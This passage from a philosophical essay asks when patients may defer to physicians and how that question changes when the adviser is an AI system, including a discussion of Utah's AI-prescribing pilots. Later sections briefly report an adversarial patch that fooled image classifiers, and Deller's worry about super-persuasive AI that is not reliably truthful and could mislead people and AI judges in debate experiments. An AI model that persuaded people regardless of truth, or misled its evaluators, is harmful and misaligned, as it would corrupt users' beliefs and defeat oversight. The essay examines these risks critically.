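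Worsnip writes in *Deference to Experts* that recent work has moved away from the no-evidence claim because the claim relies on too narrow a notion of evidence. Philosophers can reject the claim and still accept the formula. Whichever side is right about evidence, the layman's reasons depend on the expert's, as Hardwig insists. If someone had faked the carboplatin trials, the patient might still be reasonable to believe her physician, but the physician would have no good evidence to pass on.

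### Knowing at second hand

Hardwig also asks whether a layman can know what an expert tells him. He gives two possible answers and leaves the choice to his readers. Suppose an authority on cancer research tells someone that laetrile does not cure cancer, but does not show him the studies. The first answer is that the listener knows this "vicariously", without having the evidence for it. The second is that only a community knows it. On that view, no single author of the charmed-particle paper knows its result, though the 99 of them together do, and each should say "we know" rather than "I know".

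Knowing vicariously is less odd if an expert's word is evidence, because the listener then has some evidence. In a harder case, a physicist tells Hardwig that a quark is a fundamental particle, but Hardwig does not know what a quark is or what counts as a fundamental particle. It seems better to say that he knows the physicist's sentence is true than that he knows what it means. A patient who tells her family that she is having "carboplatin at AUC 5" may be in the same position.

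### Reasons to refuse

The patient who noticed the missing lymph node was a counterexample to Hardwig's claim that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he acknowledges as an expert. Hardwig himself also makes an exception for a layman who has reason to think that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them.

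Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts. An oncologist with a biased colleague can examine his arguments and judge whether they are good anyway. A patient cannot, so it is reasonable for her to ask who pays for her physician's research, even if the question would seem irrelevant between colleagues. The Swiss dentists who recommended more needless fillings when they had time to spare show that the suspicion is sometimes fair. However, learning that a dentist has few appointments only weakens the patient's reason to believe him, and gives her no reason to believe that her teeth are healthy.

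### Is the layman's trust blind?

Goldman complains that Hardwig leaves the layman's trust blind. Hardwig himself called such trust "at least partially blind" in a 1991 paper and then, as Goldman notes, dropped the qualification. If blind trust is trust that one cannot rationally justify, Hardwig lets the layman have knowledge without justification.

Whether this is fair depends on what the layman is blind to. The patient cannot see her physician's evidence, but she can see that a hospital employs the physician as an oncologist, and perhaps that the physician gains nothing by choosing one drug over another. Hardwig's formula requires reasons of this kind, so her trust is blind about the drug but not about the physician. Hardwig says little about how a layman finds such reasons, but Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts help fill that gap.

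Tyler Burge and Richard Foley would make trust easier to justify. Burge thinks a hearer can be entitled to believe a speaker without evidence that speakers are usually right. Foley says other people's opinions have "fundamental authority" for us, meaning they can reasonably influence us even when we have no special information about how reliable those people are. He contrasts this with derivative authority, which comes from reasons to think a speaker is especially well placed to know.

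Goldman suspects that they adopted these principles partly because it seemed hopeless to collect enough evidence that people generally tell the truth. He tentatively suggests that a young child might be able to collect it. When people talk to her about things like the furry cat or the toy under the piano, she can see them looking at those things, so she may learn that speakers usually talk about what they know.

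Even if Burge and Foley are right, their principles do not help the patient much. Everyone has fundamental authority, including a neighbour who tells her to refuse chemotherapy. Goldman imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether to believe it surely depends partly on whether the passer-by is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Similarly, the patient needs evidence that the physician has derivative authority, which the neighbour lacks. Burge's principle also covers only what she understands, so it would not entitle her to accept "carboplatin at AUC 5" until someone explained the term.

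### Should the expert's judgment replace her own?

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, thinks that a patient who has good reason to believe her physician should not weigh her own opinions about her treatment against the physician's. To treat someone as an authority is to let the fact that she believes something replace one's other reasons, not just add to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski thinks it is justified if the patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the physician believes than by trying to work it out herself.

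The other reasons remain. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry, but if he accepts the authority of the law, he does not weigh his hurry against it.

The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Suppose the patient gives her physician's opinion extra weight but sometimes sticks to her own. She makes mistakes at the physician's rate when she follows the physician and at her own higher rate when she doesn't. Raz concludes that she can do as well as the physician only by always following the physician's opinion.

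A numerical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a medical question has two possible answers, equally likely to begin with. The physician is right 95% of the time and the patient 60% of the time, and they reach their answers independently. They agree on the right answer in 57% of cases (0.95 × 0.6) and on the wrong one in 2% (0.05 × 0.4). Only the physician is right in another 38%, and only the patient in the remaining 3%. So when they disagree, the physician is right in 38 of 41 cases, or about 93%.

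| | How often | Confidence in the physician's answer if the patient weighs both opinions | Confidence if she preempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 59% | 97% | 95% |
| They disagree | 41% | 93% | 95% |

Both methods always choose the physician's answer, so both are right 95% of the time. They differ only in how confident the patient ends up. Weighing has a small advantage because it lets her recognize that a second opinion is more valuable when she disagrees with her physician.

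Raz's argument does count against weighing badly. If the patient stuck to her own answer in one disagreement out of ten, chosen at random, she would be right only 91.5% of the time. Zagzebski makes a similar point with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes the rest of the time. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time if they chose the occasions at random. Lackey replies that people could match the rats without preemption if they kept their other reasons but treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them every time.

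The best case for preemption may be that people are bad at weighing their own judgment against an expert's. According to Worsnip, an ideal thinker might give her own judgment a little weight, but real people tend to be overconfident, and in practice a little weight may hardly differ from none. He also thinks that someone who is incompetent to assess the evidence, not merely less competent than the expert, may do best not to try. If the patient's own answers were right only half the time, her disagreement would be no evidence against the expert, and weighing would also leave her at 95%.

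### When weighing changes the answer

The physician's 95% amounts to odds of 19 to 1, so the patient should choose a different answer only if she has stronger evidence against it. For example, if two more oncologists, each right 90% of the time, independently reject the physician's answer, the odds are 81 to 19 against it. Lackey thinks preemption has trouble with such cases, because if each expert's word replaces all other reasons, the patient cannot weigh one expert against another.

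The rarity of a disease can also outweigh an expert's word. Suppose one in 100 people like the patient has a disease, and a test for it is right 95% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. The patient tests positive, so her physician tells her she has the disease. The probability that she does is only about 16%. A good physician would know this, but Brown, in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, cites research suggesting that many doctors cannot work out what a positive screening test means.

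Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption by arguing that an expert's belief normally comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. If a physician has already considered everything behind a patient's opinion, that opinion is not independent, and the patient's disagreement gives her no reason to lower her confidence in the physician's judgment from 95% to 93%. But a physician cannot have evaluated evidence she does not have, such as an allergy missing from the patient's notes.

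Some patients may have much to contribute. According to *Patient Expertise and Medical Authority* (2024), some researchers argue that many people with long-term conditions such as arthritis have become experts at managing them. Such a patient may be right far more than 60% of the time about questions such as how much exercise brings on her pain.

In *Doctor Knows Best*, Popowicz (2021) describes seeing a dermatologist about a spreading rash and suggesting that a new foam mattress might be the cause. The dermatologist eventually said, "Forget about the mattress", and Popowicz dropped the idea. Popowicz thinks doctors' authority applies first to how a patient should weigh reasons and only indirectly to what the patient should believe. This seems a good division of labour, in which the patient can bring up a mattress or an allergy and the doctor can say how much it matters.

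Weighing can also make a difference when the patient is able to suspend belief. Arnon Keren raised this possibility against Raz's argument, which assumes only two options. Suppose the patient will believe an answer only if it is at least 94% likely. When she and her physician disagree, she will suspend belief if she weighs both opinions, but accept the physician's answer if she preempts. Zagzebski replies that experts can suspend belief too, so the patient will still do better by copying her physician. But Zagzebski grants that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably suspend belief more often. The same small difference could matter in practice if a treatment were so harsh that it was worth having only when the diagnosis was at least 94% certain.

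### Outrageous advice

Preemption seems least plausible when an expert says something absurd. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. She answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because the patient is surer that this is too many pills than she is of the physician's judgment. Lackey objects that the patient can discover this only by weighing the advice against what she already believes. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension between using evidence to find an authority and then believing what that authority says. The tension is mild as long as the patient uses evidence about the physician to choose her and lets the physician assess the evidence about the drug, but it becomes serious when the advice itself is the evidence against the physician.

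Lackey thinks some policies would work better than always deferring to an expert, such as deferring unless what he says is highly doubtful. But if a question has two possible answers, this policy does better only if the expert is wrong in more than half the cases where the patient finds his answer highly doubtful. The people who read popular articles about health became more confident and less inclined to consult an expert, which suggests that strong doubts can come from very little knowledge.

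In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, but he still defends preemption. He calls a judgment outrageous for someone if it strongly seems false to her, and he points out that such judgments can be true. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator, and someone makes it 12 metres longer. It would then be 1.9 metres from the ground on average, because lengthening a circle by 12 metres increases its radius by 12 ÷ 2π. People tend to say that it would hardly move. Anyone who rejected every expert statement that seemed absurd to her would reject the correct answer.

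Grundmann's solution is that the expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's domain, so the layperson can still use reasons from outside it. A patient needs no medical knowledge to work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second, which nobody could swallow. But if she objects that her physician has prescribed twice as much carboplatin as another woman of her size is getting, she is relying on an amateur's idea of how dosing works. On Grundmann's view, she should not use that objection against the physician's judgment.

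This solution is less helpful with another of Lackey's examples, in which a pastor tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer regards him as an authority on morality, and her reasons for rejecting his claim are moral, so they seem to fall within his domain. A defender of preemption could reply that she never had good reason to regard him as an expert. That would be plausible if, as Nguyen suspects, morality is a cognitive island, a domain where novices cannot test the experts. But the reply does not help churchgoers who grew up among people who all vouch for the pastor.

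### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks the patient should treat her physician as an adviser instead. An adviser's word is evidence, which the patient weighs with everything else she knows, as jurors do with the testimony of an expert witness. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda is relying entirely on a competent colleague, who looked at the patient's scans and told her the diagnosis but not the reasons for it. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she should not flatly assert it as an expert, because she could not respond if the patient questioned it.

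Lackey also argues that when experts disagree, a novice who cannot tell which is more reliable can still tell which one listens and explains things clearly. That is true, but choosing an oncologist this way is risky. In the experiments on explanations, people often accepted wrong answers that came with convincing arguments, so a patient who chose the clearer speaker might end up with the worse treatment.

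The desire to understand is a better reason to want an adviser. Popowicz discusses an objection from Christoph Jäger, who points out that people often go to an authority for understanding as well as true beliefs. A patient who adopts her physician's belief and sets her own reasons aside may not see how that belief fits with anything else she knows. Jäger prefers what he calls a Socratic authority, who guides others towards understanding. Zagzebski herself accepts that nobody can acquire moral understanding from an authority's testimony, although other people can help someone reach it.

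A patient can take her physician's word that she needs 600 milligrams and use the explanation only to understand the dose.

### What the patient can decide for herself

Brown argues that depending on an expert does not in itself threaten a patient's autonomy, her ability to direct her own life. A person with false beliefs about a treatment cannot tell whether it serves the things she values, so believing a reliable doctor can make her more autonomous. For example, a man needs to know that a vasectomy will make him infertile before he can decide autonomously to have one, but he can learn this from a doctor without understanding how the body produces sperm.

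Medical facts alone often do not settle what to do. In Brown's example, women with primary breast cancer can often choose between having the whole breast removed and a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy. Doctors consider neither treatment clinically superior, so a woman may reasonably decide by how she feels about her appearance or further hospital visits.

The violinist with ovarian cancer faces a similar decision about paclitaxel. Suppose her physician says that adding the drug would raise her chance of being free of cancer after two years from 25% to 30%, but would carry a one in five risk of lasting numbness in her fingers. She is in no position to dispute the figures, but they don't determine whether the extra five percentage points are worth the risk to her playing. A singer with the same cancer could believe the same figures and choose differently.

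Experts on facts are not necessarily experts on such questions. Worsnip points out that an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special expertise in balancing the risk of infection against the disruption of a child's education. An oncologist who told the violinist that her hands mattered less than her scans would also be judging outside oncology. *Defending deference* goes further, arguing that when a treatment's outcome is uncertain, doctors should defer to the patient's attitude to risk, as long as the patient endorses it on reflection.

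In practice, facts are hard to separate from values. Researchers who design a trial decide what to measure and which errors to guard against, and Brown worries that such choices influence patients' decisions without anyone noticing. The non-inferiority margin in the carboplatin trial was one such choice. A patient can ask how large it was, and whether the trial measured numbness as well as survival.

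A patient can weigh a risk only if someone tells her about it. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire, a 2015 British case that Brown discusses, an obstetrician did not tell a pregnant woman, Mrs Montgomery, that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician thought that the warning would probably make her prefer a caesarean section, and that this would not be in her interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy. The case changed British law on what doctors must disclose. The obstetrician may have understood the medical risks well, but by withholding the warning she also decided for Mrs Montgomery which of them to take.

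Trusting a doctor too much can also reduce a patient's autonomy, because she will give the doctor's word more weight than it deserves. Brown cites research in which 28% to 40% of doctors got wrong at least one of three simple numerical questions, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. But Brown thinks that even a patient who knows about these weaknesses will usually do better to defer on medical matters, because her own judgment is likely to be worse.

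When experts disagree and the patient cannot tell which is better, Hardwig says that she should suspend belief if she can. The violinist still has to choose a treatment by Monday, but she can do that without deciding whether Dr Allen or Dr Brook is right. She may reasonably take carboplatin alone, as Dr Brook recommends, because she would rather risk too little treatment than risk losing the feeling in her fingers.

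## What changes when the expert is an AI system?

Suppose the violinist also describes her case to an AI system, and it recommends taking both drugs. She can't check this advice any more than she could check her oncologists'. In *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Seger treats the two situations as alike and suggests that solving the novice's problem would at least bring us closer to solving the AI user's. That depends on how many of the things that justify a patient in believing an oncologist have counterparts in an AI system.

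### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Past success carries over to AI systems better than the other evidence Goldman thinks a novice can use to judge experts. Comparing Dr Allen's results with Dr Brook's would take hundreds of patients and two years, but a company can run a diagnostic system on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that testers can do this without knowing how the system works, by comparing its recommendations with existing data. The user still has to trust whoever supplied the correct answers. She also has to find out whether the company has replaced the model since the test, because a new model with the same name may perform differently.

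Credentials are weaker evidence of an AI system's abilities than of a human expert's. A medical degree is evidence of abilities that the examiners never tested, because people who can pass the examinations can usually do much else. That inference is riskier with an AI system, whose test results are evidence mainly of how it handles cases like those in the test. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a printed patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. To a person, the patch looks like a small psychedelic jumble of colours. When it was in the scene, the classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else was there. The patch may not work on newer systems, but a good score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the weakness.

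*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that an AI system's freedom from social and economic pressure could reduce the conflicts of interest common among human experts. This matters because people who doubt a car mechanic's recommendation mostly suspect his motives, not his knowledge, as *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making* (Holm and Ploug, 2024) observes. But the company that owns the system still has interests. Unlike some Swiss dentists, it has no empty appointments to fill, though it may earn more if users keep subscribing or choose a sponsor's product. One adjustment to the system could change the advice that every user gets.

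A system's arguments are poor evidence of its expertise. Goldman thought a patient might infer that Dr Allen knows more from her ability to answer every objection. A chatbot can answer nearly any objection whether or not it is right, and will argue the other side if asked. Lange adds that AI systems lack signs such as hesitation and self-doubt, which can reveal a human expert's uncertainty. This is true of a program that returns only a diagnosis, but less true of language models, since people judged the accuracy of their answers better when the wording reflected the model's internal probability of being right. Developers choose whether to include this sign, and a user cannot easily tell whether a confident tone reflects that probability.

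### When several models agree

A user can put the same question to five chatbots in a few minutes, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among experts who trained separately. Developers train many models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's output, so a mistake that is common on the web can turn up in all of them.

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement should raise the user's confidence from 80% to 94%, as it did with Dr Allen and her colleague. Now suppose their shared training leads the second model to repeat 90% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It is still right 80% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). But agreement now multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), from 4:1 to 6:1, which is a probability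 of about 86%.

| | How often the models agree | Confidence if they agree | Confidence if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| Shared errors | 84% | 86% | 50% |

Disagreement is as informative as before, though it happens half as often. Since the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. A second model is therefore more useful for revealing a possible error than for confirming an answer. An oncologist probably shares fewer of the first model's mistakes than a second model does, so her agreement may be stronger evidence if she formed her opinion before seeing the model's.

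### Where the chain of trust ends

Hardwig's chain of people who rely on one another must end with a person or group that has the evidence, such as the 99 physicists. Scientific instruments used to fit this account because, as Koskinen explains, a scientist who does not understand her instrument trusts the engineers who do, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts the people who built it.

Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant about it, and *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of being she is, she never could. An infusion pump is opaque to a violinist only in the first sense, because she could study engineering. A large neural network is essentially opaque to everyone, because its computations are too fast and complex for any person to follow. If a physician relies on such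 a system, the patient relies on the physician and the physician relies on the developer, who does not have the reasons for the recommendation either.

Lim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI models learned to identify patients' race from X-rays and other medical images, which trained professionals could not do. Obvious clues such as build, age and tissue density did not account for the models' success. No radiologist sees what the models respond to, so someone who believes a model's answer about an X-ray cannot trace it back to a human expert's observation.

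The chain can still end with people who have tested the model and have its track record as evidence, even if they cannot explain how it reached a particular answer. If an expert's word is evidence, that track record can be enough, whether the source is a physician or a program.

With an AI system, there may be no way to find out whether this case is an exception. If an oncologist proposes 600 milligrams of carboplatin, a colleague can ask whether she allowed for the patient's muscle loss. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) argues that even a patient who cannot assess what a physician knows can ask about the physician's evidence and consistency, and that the physician owes the patient an answer. A chatbot will answer too, but its answer may not describe what produced the recommendation.

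### Koskinen on accountability

Koskinen thinks that opacity also leaves scientists with no one to trust, and that testing cannot make up for this. She distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, such as our reliance on a rope. Scientists who use a colleague's data trust her not to have invented it or collected it carelessly, and to have made acceptable value judgments, for example about which risks were worth taking. Only someone who can take responsibility for her actions can deserve this trust, so scientists can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. With a telescope, they can trust the developers instead, but an AI system's developers do not understand it well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it.

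Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science fits with the trust that science needs, though she does not tell scientists to stop using AI. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can use validation, robustness tests, its history of success and expert knowledge to show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen accepts this as a description of what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

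Another reply is that people are opaque too. An oncologist cannot trace how she came to recognise a tumour, yet people still believe her. Koskinen answers that science does not accept an opaque mental process as a justification. A researcher has to defend her idea with public reasons that others can examine, however she got it, and there may be no such reasons for an AI output. Koskinen agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it separately. For example, once a proof has been machine-checked, it does not matter how the model found it.

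Koskinen's argument is weaker where it ties responsibility to full understanding. A hospital is responsible for its surgeons' mistakes even though it can't observe their thinking, and a drug company can be liable for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. An AI company can likewise be held responsible for how it tested its system, what it told users and what harm followed. This responsibility gives the company a reason to test carefully, though it doesn't create the kind of trust one has in an honest colleague. For a patient deciding what to believe, careful testing matters more than having someone to blame.

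Her point about value judgments is harder to answer. If a system ranks treatments by expected survival and gives no weight to numb fingers, the violinist needs someone who knows this and will tell her.

### Explanations or validation?

Medical ethicists debate a practical version of this dispute. Sune Holm sets out the two sides in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023). On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if she is offered an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices.

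Supporters of validation point out that doctors have always used treatments they did not understand. Funer reports two examples from the philosopher London: aspirin, which doctors prescribed for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and lithium, which they still prescribe that way. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because trials show that they help.

They also doubt that the available explanations explain much. A heat map colours the parts of a lung scan that most influenced the system, but does not show which features of those parts mattered. A clinician is likely to assume they were the features she would have looked for herself. A second program usually produces the explanation afterwards, so the explanation may be plausible but have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Holm replies that idealised scientific models, such as the ideal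 gas law, also simplify and still explain. He admits that explanation methods would have to meet the same standards as validated scientific models. So a clinician who asks for explanations still needs somebody to validate them.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug trial usually measures how patients fare, whereas a test of a diagnostic system may measure only how often it gives the right answer, which does not help a patient unless someone acts on it sensibly. The advocates of validation whom Holm quotes do set a demanding standard, asking for proof that patients' health improves in many different populations. Physicians have also learned which patients should not take lithium, and they would need to learn which patients an AI system tends to fail on.

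Holm's main argument for explanations concerns decisions that patients and clinicians make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and lists the side effects. Her clinician knows that the system is accurate but cannot say why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks this leaves the clinician poorly placed to help the patient decide.

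That seems right about the example, but the problem may be that the system only ranks the treatments, not that it is opaque. The patient needs to know her chances of survival and of each side effect under each treatment. A validated system could give her those figures without anyone knowing how it calculated them, and she could weigh them as the violinist weighed a better chance of remission against numb fingers. With a bare ranking, some of that weighing has already been done for her. Holm himself says that no AI output can settle what a patient should do, because that depends partly on her values.

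Lim and colleagues defend transparency for a different reason: it may make physicians better. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. If the model had been opaque, she could have deferred to it and the patient would have done just as well, but she would have learned nothing to help the next patient. In another case, she might see that the transparent model had used ethnicity wrongly and overrule it.

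Lim and colleagues do not claim that this makes transparency necessary, and they grant that greater accuracy could outweigh the benefit of transparency. Also, only someone who can assess the reasons can get that benefit.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a compromise in which physicians check an AI system closely at first and less closely as its record grows. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. It is one of three AI pilots the state added that month, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with their phones. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and anyone who needs more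 than a treatment applied to the skin goes to a clinician.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
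| Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

The first stage protects patients well but provides little evidence about rare harms. If one prescription in 100 caused a serious reaction, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance among 500. Physicians can also stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so a clean result there is partly due to their checks.

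The last stage could miss mistakes that cause no complaint, such as unnecessary prescriptions. If ten of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of including none of the ten.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether the system is right. The reviewers see its prescription before they judge it, and in the dermatology experiment, even physicians deferred more when they saw the system's diagnosis first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes an earlier pilot in which a system recommended renewing existing prescriptions. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting every renewal that either physician found appropriate raises the figure to 97%. The second opinion may well have been the better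 one, but this way of counting can only increase the agreement rate.

A patient in the acne pilot can find out who is checking the system and who is liable if it harms her, so she does not have to evaluate it herself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the state does not endorse the technology, and it forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The company must also label advertisements and disclose sponsors. So someone is accountable for the system even if nobody fully understands it. However, the state's oversight depends partly on monthly reports from the company itself.

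Acne is an easy place to start because the treatments are low-risk and the patient can see whether her skin has improved, though not whether it would have improved anyway. The same stages would work much less well for chemotherapy, where reviewers might have to wait years to learn whether the system's advice was good.

### Should users defer to an AI system?

If a system did have an excellent record, a user might wonder whether its answers should replace her own judgment, as Zagzebski thinks a physician's should. Lange argues that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, meaning sources that are much better placed than the user to reach the truth in some domain and can help her reach it. Goldman's definition of an expert requires true beliefs, which AI systems may not have. Lange takes this as a reason to reject such definitions, because he finds it obvious that people already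 use AI systems as authorities. One could reply that people also use thermometers, and nobody calls a thermometer an authority. Which word is right hardly matters to the user, who needs to know how much weight to give the answer.

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the usual objections to it become stronger. Physicians sometimes overlook what a patient knows, but patients expect that and may speak up. A user impressed by an AI system's success may instead assume it has already considered everything she could tell it. If she replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output, she has no reasons left about the matter itself.

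He proposes that the output should count as one reason among others. The user should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

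Otherwise, she should defer.

In practice this is closer to preemption than it sounds, because a user who notices none of the four simply accepts the answer. It also requires her to notice things a novice may miss. The violinist can see that Dr Brook disagrees with the system, and she knows whether she told it about her hands, but she cannot know whether the testers included enough women as frail as she is unless someone tells her. Lange accepts that a system should give users the means to detect such problems, and he thinks few current systems easily qualify. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

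His proposal may do more for experts. An oncologist who always follows the system could gradually lose the ability to notice when it is wrong, and her patients depend on that ability. Having to keep looking for exceptions would require her to maintain it.

### Persuasion without truth

Lange worries about people who accept a system's answers without reasons, while Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, worries about systems that can supply excellent-sounding reasons for anything. He expects AI to become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and thinks training difficulties make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both things happen, they will be a defeater, like the blue light shining on the widget, and the fact that an argument is convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

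The damage would extend to arguments that people make. Suppose people's arguments convince a listener 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A convincing argument should then raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that half the arguments she meets come from a system that convinces her 99% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, and that she cannot tell which half. A convincing argument should then raise her confidence only to about 59%, even if an honest friend thought of it. Deller adds that such systems could encourage motivated reasoning, since anyone who wanted to believe something could get good-sounding arguments for it.

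Some evidence supports his first premise. The newsletter *Believe Me* describes experiments in which AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than elite debaters and professional fundraisers did. The humans caught up only when the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed. This suggests that much of the advantage may come from how much a system can say and how fast, which does not amount to an ability to convince anyone of anything.

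*Sophistry on steroids* (2025) takes a milder view. It argues that some worries about persuasive AI may be exaggerated, and that the central danger is that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments people use in moral and political discussion. Competition might help with both problems, since persuasive AI systems in the debate experiments misled AI judges less when they had an opponent.

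A convincing argument was already weak evidence for a patient with no medical training, so she has less to lose than Deller's argument might suggest. People who can now tell good arguments from bad ones have the most to lose, including experts in their own fields and ordinary citizens on subjects they know well. Certificates, such as a highlighted path through a maze, would keep their value.

### When experts are the novices

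Experts can be in the patient's position too. Holm and Ploug note that clinicians routinely rely on pathology and scan reports they can't easily discuss with whoever wrote them, and that an AI system may in future write some of these reports alone. A radiologist who has studied X-rays for years is still a novice about the claim that a model has identified a patient's race from one.

Mathematicians met an extreme case in 2026 with Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need more than 12 years to read it. Mathematicians already had a human proof of that theorem, but they had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, when they checked an AI-written proof of it by computer in November. A mathematician who has not worked through that proof can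 learn from the checker that the hypothesis is true, but not why. She is still better placed than most people, because she can read the formal statement and see that it is the Riemann hypothesis.
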